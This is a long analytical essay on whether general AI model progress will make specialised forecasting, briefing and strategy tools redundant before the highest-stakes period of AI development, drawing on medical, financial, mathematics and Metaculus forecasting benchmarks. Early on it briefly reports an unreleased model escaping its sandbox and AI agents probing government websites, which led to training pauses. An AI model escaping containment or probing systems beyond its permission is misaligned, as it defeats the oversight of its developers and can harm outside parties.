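# Will general AI progress deliver adequate reasoning tools before crunch time?

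## What does it mean to say that reasoning tools will arrive by default?

Reasoning tools are AI systems that people use to improve their own judgment, for instance by forecasting events, summarising research or working through a strategic choice. Some researchers and funders want to build them quickly, so that governments and AI companies have good ones before AI development reaches its most dangerous period. According to the redundancy objection, this work adds little, because each generation of general-purpose models is better at forecasting, summarising and advising, so the tools will come anyway.

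### A decision about a training run

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company wanted time to tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called even six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models.

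OpenAI had stopped under more pressure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* then reported a second pause in three months.

Suppose a company's board, or a government with the power to order a halt, has a week to make this choice. It would want forecasts. How likely is a rival to release a stronger model during a six-week pause? How likely is six weeks of extra work to fix the fault? If the company pauses, will anyone else? Most of these questions are conditional on the decision, which makes them more useful than a general prediction about AI but also harder to score afterwards.

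It would also want a digest of the incident logs, the test results, and the research on whether the proposed safeguards have worked elsewhere, limited to what is relevant to the decision but with disagreements kept in. Forethought, a research group that has published much of the thinking on such tools, has sketched "automated deep briefings" that would prepare any decision-maker the way a good executive assistant does before a meeting.

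The board would also want advice on what would happen if it stopped completely, slowed down, carried on under tighter controls, or offered its rivals a joint pause. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes one way software could help. The user enters a situation and a proposed action. The system identifies the main actors, has a model play each of them, and uses another model as game master to decide what happens next. It runs the game hundreds of times and reports which outcomes recur and which moments determine them.

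### What people could already use

The board could put all its questions today to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. Developers have two main ways to get more out of such a model without pretraining a new one. They can change the model through post-training, which is further training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers and acts. Or they can leave the model unchanged and build a scaffold around it, which is software that directs the model's work through prompts, searches, tools and repeated calls, and combines the results.

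In 2026, Scott Alexander tried out a forecasting scaffold sold by the company FutureSearch on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked it how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents (copies of the model that each do part of the job) and gone through 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7 per cent, with reasons and 212 sources, for $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 5 to 10 per cent depending on how one read the question. The three forecasts were similar, though nobody will know which was right until 2040. Both systems were cheap enough to consult about a news story.

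In this dispute, reasoning tools arrive "by default" if they come from ordinary model development, commercial incentives and ordinary use, without effort aimed at improving society's judgment. A specialised system can therefore arrive by default if a hedge fund pays for it, but the same system counts as deliberate work if a charity pays for it because legislators ought to have it. FutureSearch has both kinds of funding, since it sells forecasts and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has paid it to develop tests of AI forecasting. Quite a lot of the field has similarly mixed funding, which makes it hard to say afterwards what would have happened without the grants.

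The deadline in the dispute is crunch time, the period around the automation of AI research when decisions about AI have the highest stakes and there is the least time to make them. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the default path from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence might take twelve months. Given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch that to ten years or longer. The objection depends heavily on how close crunch time is, but one can state it without settling that question.

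### Where the dispute came from

In *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden wanted good AI advice on problems that advanced AI would soon create, including the risk that AI systems seize power, the moral status of digital minds, and how nations could coordinate if AI progress suddenly accelerated. He conceded that one of the best arguments for leaving such problems alone today is that AI can help solve them later. But he replied that AI might become good at analysing these problems only after it had become good at the things that cause them, and its advice would then come too late for the decisions that needed it. He therefore proposed speeding up the analytical abilities relative to the dangerous ones.

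He had another reason for starting early, which would hold even if the models improved very quickly. Trust takes time to build, and an organisation that begins now can have a track record by the time the stakes rise. People may also be more willing to rely on a method before they can tell which side of their disputes it will favour. Once an AI system has contradicted someone's politics, that person has a motive to call it unreliable.

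Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024) discusses the objection at greater length. ("Epistemics" is the field's word for how people come to know things.) Finnveden expected much of the work that improves AI forecasting or analysis in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years. Some of it would be superseded because methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods that build in human know-how, an observation known as the bitter lesson. In other cases, companies with far larger budgets would do the same thing better. He advised against building what others will build better, but still recommended working on projects that last, such as getting AI systems to write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk so that later models can train on them.

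In the fullest argument against waiting, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urged people to accelerate helpful applications "instead of waiting for them to emerge". They accepted that market forces would produce most valuable applications fairly soon after these became feasible, and they found it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. They thought deliberate effort might gain only weeks or a few months for a tool with obvious buyers, but many months or even years for one that has few customers or that few people can picture. They argued that even a small gain could matter at a time of rapid progress, because a protective ability might then arrive before the danger it guards against instead of after it. They suggested that about 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or irrecoverable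 collapse) should focus on accelerating such applications.

The participants in this exchange disagree about when reasoning tools will arrive, by a matter of months, and about how much has to happen after a tool exists before it matters. None of them claims that the tools would never appear without special effort.

The objection has since gained support from people who favour deliberate work on these tools. Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* notes that model quality was the central bottleneck two years earlier and is much less of one now. Many useful tools could run on existing models, but nobody has built them. However, AI is taking over more and more of research and software development, and the article expects that anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. If so, a small team needs a good reason to start a three-year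 project that a large computing budget could complete in a few weeks.

### The objection as premises

Stated in full, the redundancy objection needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. General progress raises the underlying ability. Each new frontier model forecasts, synthesises and strategises better, even if nobody aimed at those skills.
2. Ordinary use shows that ability. Someone who types a question into a standard assistant gets roughly the best answer the model could give.
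3. Markets or automated development supply whatever else is needed, such as scaffolds, data, interfaces and means of checking the output.
4. All this happens early enough for people to use the tools when the important decisions come up.

A separate argument leads to the same conclusion and needs none of these:

5. Deliberate effort could not change the timing much.

Premises 2 and 3 can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a standard assistant gives much worse answers than the same model gives with better prompts, a scaffold or further training, a difference known as the elicitation gap. Premise 2 is then false, but the objection survives if some firm sells the scaffold. Premise 3 can similarly make up for a failure of premise 1. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI help with negotiation, moral philosophy, policy design and collective truth-seeking "doesn't necessarily have to be good by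 default", because models are weaker the further a task is from software engineering and machine learning. The objector's best reply, which Cotra also gave, is that by crunch time AI systems will by definition be very good at AI research, and people could direct that research at whatever the models still do badly. The objection then depends on premise 3 instead of premise 1, and specifically on someone choosing to spend the computing power that way. The companies' safety plans call for a similar change of direction, and Cotra guesses that if these plans fail, the most likely reason is that the companies never seriously make the change.

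Premise 4 has no such backup, because tools that arrive too late won't help, however good they are. If the four premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. But they are not independent, because fast general progress makes premises 1 and 3 more likely and premise 4 less likely. It brings crunch time nearer and leaves less time for people to adopt the tools. An objector therefore can't count rapid improvement in the models as support for every premise.

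Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the clearest statement of the argument in premise 5, listing several ways deliberate work could end up making no difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may respond to a charity's project by dropping equivalent work of their own, leaving the total unchanged. Automation may later make the work trivially easy to repeat. Or a change in the underlying technology may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier generations of translation software. The appendix still favours acting, arguing that these effects can take a year or two to appear and that a short-lived gain is enough if it comes at the right moment.

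Premise 5 is much more pessimistic than the other four, which imply that the tools will be there. It could be true even if the tools are late or bad, because it is only the claim that nobody could have done much about it. Someone who accepts premise 5 and rejects premise 4 should stop funding reasoning tools and worry that they will be late or bad.

### Adequate for what?

All five premises are about tools that are good enough, and people in the dispute judge that by at least three different standards, often without saying which.

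One standard is equality with top human experts. It is the easiest to test, at least for forecasting, because questions resolve and AI and human scores can be compared. The evidence so far supports the objection by this standard. Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten in mid-2026 that the best AI forecasters and the best human superforecasters were too close to tell apart.

A tool can also be judged by whether it improves a real decision, compared with whatever the board would otherwise have relied on, which may be a hunch and a hurried memo. This standard can be much easier to meet. Forethought's *Design sketches* argues that a system well short of superforecaster level could still beat intuition and punditry if it fitted smoothly into people's work. But the standard can also be harder to meet, because a tool that matches the best human forecasters on elections doesn't help a board whose question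 is unrelated to elections or is one where the best humans are also guessing.

The most demanding standard is that decision-makers trust the tool and use it. The most likely early users are governments and companies. According to the same design sketches, even a tool that would benefit the whole organisation needs a particular person inside who wants it and will stake their reputation and budget on getting it adopted. Forethought warns that an early but mediocre product could gain trust, recommend itself over its rivals and become very hard to replace, so reliance on a tool should count towards adequacy only where the tool deserves it.

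Alexander used himself as an example of the difficulty. He asked the AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch estimated 1 per cent and Preseen 2.2 per cent. The movement he belongs to had recently put its money and energy into supporting such a treaty. He stayed hopeful because, he reasoned, these systems had not proved themselves on this kind of question, and AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He then noticed that he had been complaining about people who stubbornly refused to trust AI forecasters, but had dismissed the first forecast that went against his own hopes.

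The same exchange could take place in the boardroom, where the directors lean towards a pause because they expect their rivals to join it. A tool whose record equals that of the best human forecasters puts the chance of that at 2 per cent. The tool passes the expert test, but the directors reply that nothing in its record resembles this question, and they vote as they would have without it. They may be right, since a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence that the tool can predict an unprecedented agreement. But they have no way to find out within the week how far its record applies to their question, and a more capable model would not give them one unless someone had already run the tests.

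## Will better general models overtake specialised reasoning tools?

FutureSearch sells a forecaster built as a scaffold around a general model, and customers pay for whatever the scaffold adds. A stronger model might forecast just as well without the scaffold. Finnveden expected the same of many reasoning tools because of the bitter lesson, named after an essay by Rich Sutton.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

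In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation end up far ahead of methods which build in human knowledge. He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. Most researchers, he wrote, work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program.

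He gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision programs once looked for edges and other features that researchers had picked out by hand, but now use neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions.

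Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" claims less than its reputation suggests. He wrote that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, and that this need not conflict with using general methods that scale with computation, though the two compete for researchers' time. He gave no timetable, and his examples are decades apart. A general method also doesn't have to be a general-purpose model. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, had special hardware and software and could only play chess, but it fits the lesson because search is a general method. By the same reasoning, a system that only forecasts could fit the lesson if it had learned to forecast from millions of machine-written questions.

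An argument from Sutton's essay against specialised reasoning tools therefore needs several steps that he did not supply:

1. Methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. (Sutton's claim.)
2. Specialised reasoning tools consist mostly of built-in human knowledge. (Added.)
3. Frontier models are the best way to exploit computation, so they will overtake the tools. (Added.)
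4. This will happen before the tools have done much good. (Added.)
5. Once a better model exists, the tool has nothing to add to it. (Added.)

The second step holds for a prompt that dictates how to think about a question, but not for a scaffold that asks a model the same question 50 times and takes a vote. The fifth step is doubtful for any scaffold that can run on the new model as easily as on the old one. Chess programs full of human knowledge had to play against search programs, whereas a forecasting scaffold runs on the model that is supposed to replace it. How often the added steps hold is an empirical question, and medicine has the best-documented history.

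### How a general model overtook a medical one

MedQA is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model tuned for medicine, was the first model to pass, with 67.2 per cent. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Mahdavi, 2023) reported 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM's successor, Med-PaLM 2, which combined a better base model with medical fine-tuning and more elaborate prompting. GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of the time, scored 81.4 per cent when the prompt included five sample questions.

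Six months later GPT-4 was ahead. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and built a scaffold called Medprompt. GPT-4 first works through a bank of practice questions and writes out its reasoning, and Medprompt discards any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. For each exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers each exam question five times, with the options shuffled each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2 per cent, making 27 per cent fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 with far fewer calls per question.

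Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering about as much as in medicine. Reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for the prompt also gave a better score than reasoning that clinicians wrote, 86.9 per cent against 83.8, which is close to what Sutton would have predicted.

The dates are a problem for the redundancy objection, however. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the Med-PaLM 2 paper appeared. The general model that would later beat Med-PaLM 2 was already on sale, but for eight months ordinary use would not have shown what it could do on this exam. The episode supports the premise that general progress raises the underlying ability, but counts against the premise that ordinary use reveals it.

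Then the scaffold lost most of its value as well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that it scored 96.0 per cent on MedQA with a plain prompt. It also scored 98.2 per cent on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, so it had not just memorised the answers. Medprompt's approach of showing the model how to reason had helped GPT-4, but putting five sample questions in the prompt lowered o1-preview's score. Medprompt also used more computation by asking each question several times and taking a vote, which still helped on every test.

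The older GPT-4 with Medprompt still beat o1-preview on one test of clinical knowledge, by 95.8 per cent to 93.6. Cheaper models with scaffolds also remained good value. Running all of MedQA cost roughly $5 at 88 per cent accuracy, $50 at 92 per cent and $500 at 96 per cent. The $50 option was a cheaper general model with Medprompt.

This is strong evidence, but only about one kind of task. Medprompt needs a bank of questions with known answers, like those medical schools have. A board deciding whether to pause a training run doesn't have one. The comparison also doesn't show how medical tuning would have affected GPT-4, since Med-PaLM 2 started from a different model. Medprompt's developers, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, thought that tuning and prompting might well complement each other. Developers have also kept working on specialised medical models, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical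 Domain*, a survey from 2025, has a whole section on them.

### BloombergGPT

Something similar happened in finance, over a shorter time and at greater expense. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues described a model with 50 billion weights in *BloombergGPT* (March 2023). About half its training text came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over four decades. They argued that a general model could serve many of the company's needs, but that most of its work was financial and called for a specialised one. Their model beat the general models they compared it with. *FinGPT* (2023) put the cost of training it at $2.67 million and warned that such a model could quickly go out of date because markets change.

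GPT-4 came out the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with Bloomberg's published results and with small models that others had trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
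| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Picking out names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering chains of numerical questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the expensive specialist on three of the four tasks, with its largest lead on the numerical questions, which needed the most reasoning. It lost to cheap single-task models on two tasks, but those models are brittle. The one that beat it at picking out names scored only 17.2 when trained on text from outside finance. Specialised systems may therefore still be useful for narrow, well-defined jobs with good data. Most of what a board would want from a reasoning tool is closer to the numerical questions, where GPT-4 beat the specialist easily.

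Bloomberg's archive could stay valuable long after the model trained on it had fallen behind, because a newer model could search the same documents.

### What scaffolds add to the models of 2026

Scaffolding still produces very large gains on some tests, which we would not expect if better models simply absorbed their scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The adapted scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

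That 37-point difference came from better management of the model's memory, without any advice on how to play. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this sort of work themselves. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the scaffold of Codex, its agent product, and the two together completed a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its previous system.

Mathematics offers a closer comparison between a model alone and a scaffold built by outsiders. First Proof (2026), a non-profit run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never been made public. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, without human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7 problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold, solved 9 for $1,888.

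*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of its scaffold, in which one model wrote a proof and another criticised it over many rounds. The author model could consult a council of other models or request a calculation. The scaffold wiped the critic's history every three rounds and returned a proof as finished only if a fresh critic also accepted it. On one problem in June, a critic that had followed the whole exchange accepted an incomplete proof seven times, and fresh critics rejected it every time.

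For a reasoning tool, the citations may matter more than the extra proofs. Referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, and that many treated the routine steps in detail while hurrying over the hardest one. An official would find those faults very hard to spot in a briefing.

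ProofCouncil's extra answers compared with Astra may be due as much to the additional models and computation as to the author and critic. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil also called a Pro version of Astra, two Claude models and a Gemini model, and spent 52 times as much as Astra. None of the five systems spent that much on Astra alone. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, notes more generally that researchers cannot credit a gain to a scaffold without comparing systems on equal budgets.

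Scaffolds also do not always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, another 2026 paper, lists the other scores. MerLean, a scaffold that used Astra together with a second OpenAI model, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five, in a test that deducted marks for wrong answers. Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, spent about $2,000 and solved none, so heavy spending did not make up for a weaker model.

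In June, ProofCouncil ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and solved 6 of 10 problems, at about $350 each. One of its four failures was due to technical errors. On the other nine problems, GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved 4, at about $12 each. By October, a new model with no scaffold did about as well as the best scaffold had in the summer, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The problems were different and may not have been equally hard, but a difference in difficulty can't explain such a large gap in cost. Anyone who had kept the June version of ProofCouncil would have wasted money, but the team moved the scaffold to the new models and it was ahead again.

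This is why the fifth step of the argument against specialised tools is the weakest. A better model can make one version of a scaffold unnecessary while scaffolds in general remain useful. The evidence on whether this also holds for forecasting comes from tournaments where scaffolds and plain models answer the same questions.

The price matters less for reasoning tools than for mathematics. First Proof raises the concern that the cost of computation could shut some mathematicians out of research. A board deciding whether to halt a training run would gladly pay $1,888 for modestly better advice, provided it could tell the advice was better.

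### Finnveden's test for durable work

In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden essentially advises that work intended to last should become more useful as computation grows. It should also avoid what industry already has strong reasons to do well, such as teaching models to handle longer tasks or learning how to train them on synthetic data.

Fixed reasoning steps fail the first condition. Many forecasting scaffolds have had the model find a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), list the arguments on each side, and then adjust its estimate. Finnveden expected future forecasters to keep using base rates, but to move back and forth between considerations as the question required. What happened to Medprompt's worked examples suggests he was right.

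General scaffolding for memory, tools and computer control meets the first condition because it makes good use of computation. It fails the second because OpenAI and its competitors will build it regardless, and they know more about their own models than outsiders do.

The automatic question generators that Finnveden recommended clearly meet the first condition, since with more computation they can write and resolve more questions about the next day's news. It is less certain that they meet the second, because a company that decided to train a better forecaster would want this data and could produce far more of it than a charity could. Ground truth also becomes scarcer as the forecasting horizon lengthens, so for forecasts more than a year ahead Finnveden expected to rely on human feedback, guided by what shorter forecasts had shown about which kinds of argument to trust.

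Benchmarks do well on both conditions, since a good one sets a target for every later model, however that model is built. But they become less useful as models improve. By 2024, Nori and colleagues suspected that o1-preview had reached the limit of what MedQA could measure, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Replacements can be much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and tested five AI models on them with a budget of $300 per problem. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3 per cent, and the other four solved none. Such a benchmark may last a year or two, so a funder who wants durable results should probably pay for a team that keeps making new benchmarks.

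Finnveden also listed some less obvious work that has to begin early. One way to test a forecaster is to ask about past events while hiding everything written afterwards. That requires reliably dated text, which is hard to get because people edit web pages. A model trained on text in chronological order would help, but its developer has to choose that order before an expensive training run starts. Experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth are even more urgent, because researchers cannot hide the past few years from a person as they can from an AI system.

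### When a short lead is enough

A tool that fails both conditions for lasting usefulness could still matter if it is better than general models at the right moment. Finnveden cared most about the systems people would use in the highest-stakes period around the development of transformative AI. He also saw some value in temporary gains, partly because people who build one tool learn how to improve the next model faster. On this view, a forecasting tool that outperforms the plain model for only six months is still useful if, during those months, a government decides whether to order a halt.

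A temporary lead helps only if it falls during crunch time, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4 on MedQA for six months, and Medprompt's lead lasted ten. A tool finished today and never updated will probably be obsolete by crunch time, unless crunch time is very close. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for a team that can rebuild its tool for each new model than for a project that builds one and moves on.

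The team's lead then depends critically on how quickly it can update its scaffold. Suppose a strong new model appears every four months and the team needs two months to adapt and test its scaffold, so it is ahead about half the time. If new models start to arrive every two months, it is never ahead for long enough to matter. AI agents could also speed up the rebuilding, but somebody still has to check that the new version gives better answers, and most strategic questions have no known correct answers to check against.

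The team also needs access to the best models. Finnveden feared that outside projects would become uncompetitive once AI companies had much stronger systems in-house, and he wanted people inside the companies working on these tools before that happened. The First Proof results show how this could happen. If a company's unreleased model is as far ahead of the public ones as Astra was of GPT-5.5 Pro, its staff could ask it directly and do about as well as outsiders using a public model with a good scaffold, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The company's decisions might then be reasonably well informed, while a regulator that had to rely on the outsiders' tool would be a generation behind the company.

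Even with the right timing and models, a specialised tool has to improve results enough to change a decision, and its lead must not exist only because a company dropped its own similar product. Two more proofs out of ten is a real gain for a mathematician, who can publish them, but a board with one decision to make will usually make the same decision with a somewhat better forecast. The case for specialised tools is strongest where the plain model makes a specific and serious mistake that a scaffold reliably catches, as the fresh critics did with the incomplete proof.

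## How well do general models forecast, and what do specialised systems add?

Forecasting is the easiest reasoning skill to score, because the event eventually happens or it doesn't. Researchers have therefore been able to test the redundancy objection by comparing how plain general models, models with elaborate scaffolds, and expert humans answer the same kinds of question.

### Scoring a forecast

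The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, their Brier score will be worse by (p − q)² on average than if they had said p. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01, so a small difference between two Brier scores can reflect sizeable errors.

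Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses another rule to compare AI bots with professional forecasters. If the event happens, the bot's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot's probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bot said 0.6 and the professionals said 0.7. The ratio is about 0.857, its logarithm is about −0.154, and the bot scores about −15. If the event doesn't happen, the formula compares the probabilities that the two sides gave to that outcome, 0.4 and 0.3, and the bot gains about 29. If the professionals were exactly right about the 70 per cent, the bot would lose 15 points seven times in ten and gain 29 three times in ten, which averages out at about −2. To average −20 it would have to say 39 per cent.

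### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run AI forecasting tournaments since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their past accuracy, answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

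Metaculus then ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered, took the best ten, and combined their forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way and compared the two teams on the questions they shared. Because the bots qualified on separate questions, a lucky streak could not both get a bot into the team and inflate the team's score. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

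| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is a small fraction of the points a bot would lose by forecasting 60 per cent when the true probability was 70. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove they are equal. In the spring, the results on 99 shared questions were compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

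The bots' scores got worse in the first half of 2025, even though the models were improving. Metaculus suggested at the time that this was because it had just added numerical and multiple-choice questions, and because the Pros had learned to work as a team and borrow each other's methods. The bots did very badly on the multiple-choice questions, averaging −32.9 in Q2 2025. Since the scores measure the gap between bots and Pros, and both were changing, they are a poor guide to how fast either improved. But neither explanation comes close to accounting for the jump of nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

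Individual rankings shifted in the same direction a little later. In Q2 2025, every Pro finished above every bot. Nine of the ten Pros did so in spring 2026, and four did in the summer. Combining bots still improves their forecasts, as it does with people, as long as the bots are good. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

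People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that Preseen's forecaster came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thought they were close. He works with Preseen, though the standings are public.

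### The model or the scaffold?

Most of the bots that matched the Pros were specialised systems, so their results don't yet show that the redundancy objection is right. The objection holds only if a general model does about as well when someone simply asks it. Metaculus runs its own bots for this comparison. Each one searches for news, runs a roughly 30-line prompt five times, and combines the answers. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. Metaculus uses this prompt with dozens of models, so any difference in their scores comes mostly from the model.

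A simple forecasting bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th of 55 bots in the third quarter of 2024. Over the next three quarters it came 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its prompt had hardly changed, but its competitors had newer models. In the quarter when it came 82nd, the same bot running on OpenAI's o3 came 2nd.

This strongly supports the objection. Someone whose only change over a year was switching to each new model would have stayed near the top and beaten almost everyone working on scaffolds. Metaculus concluded in 2025 that model choice mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure added marginal gains.

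The GPT-4o bot wasn't a perfect control. Metaculus changed the bot's news source after the first quarter and adjusted its prompt slightly, and OpenAI updated the model, though most of these changes should have helped. Ranks also depend on who else enters. A companion bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 13th of 55 to 54th of 96, though its rank improved at times in between. But the GPT-4o bot's drop from 4th to 82nd is too large for these details to explain.

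The best simple bot, whichever model it ran on, then began to fall behind too. It had come 1st in Q1 2025 and 2nd of 96 in Q2, but it fell to 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. By then a strong model with a fixed prompt was no longer enough to reach the top ten, because other bot makers were getting better forecasts from the models. Metaculus attributes the change to models having become much better at working inside forecasting scaffolds. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question, and combines several runs.

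This counts against the redundancy objection. General progress did raise the models' underlying ability, as the objection's first premise requires, but people who had built something around the model gained more than ordinary users did. The second premise, that ordinary use shows what a model can do, therefore became less true as the models improved.

However, the simple bot's decline is weaker evidence for the value of scaffolds than it looks. Both 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are just outside the top tenth, so its relative position worsened during 2025 and then held steady. Metaculus also kept its own bots fixed throughout each season, while competitors could switch to new models. The best simple bot of the spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent value of scaffolds must therefore come from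 newer models.

Newer models did not obviously help the simple bot. When Metaculus scored its own bots against each other in the spring, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, both with high reasoning effort, while the much older o3 averaged 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so the order means little. But if a plain prompt were enough to bring out each model's ability, GPT-5.2 would probably have beaten o3 more clearly.

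The Metaculus Cup allows a rough comparison with people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that a simple bot running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news search placed 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring Cup. Most of those people answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was again 33rd, in the lower half. The best scaffold, Preseen's specialised forecaster, came third in the same contest.

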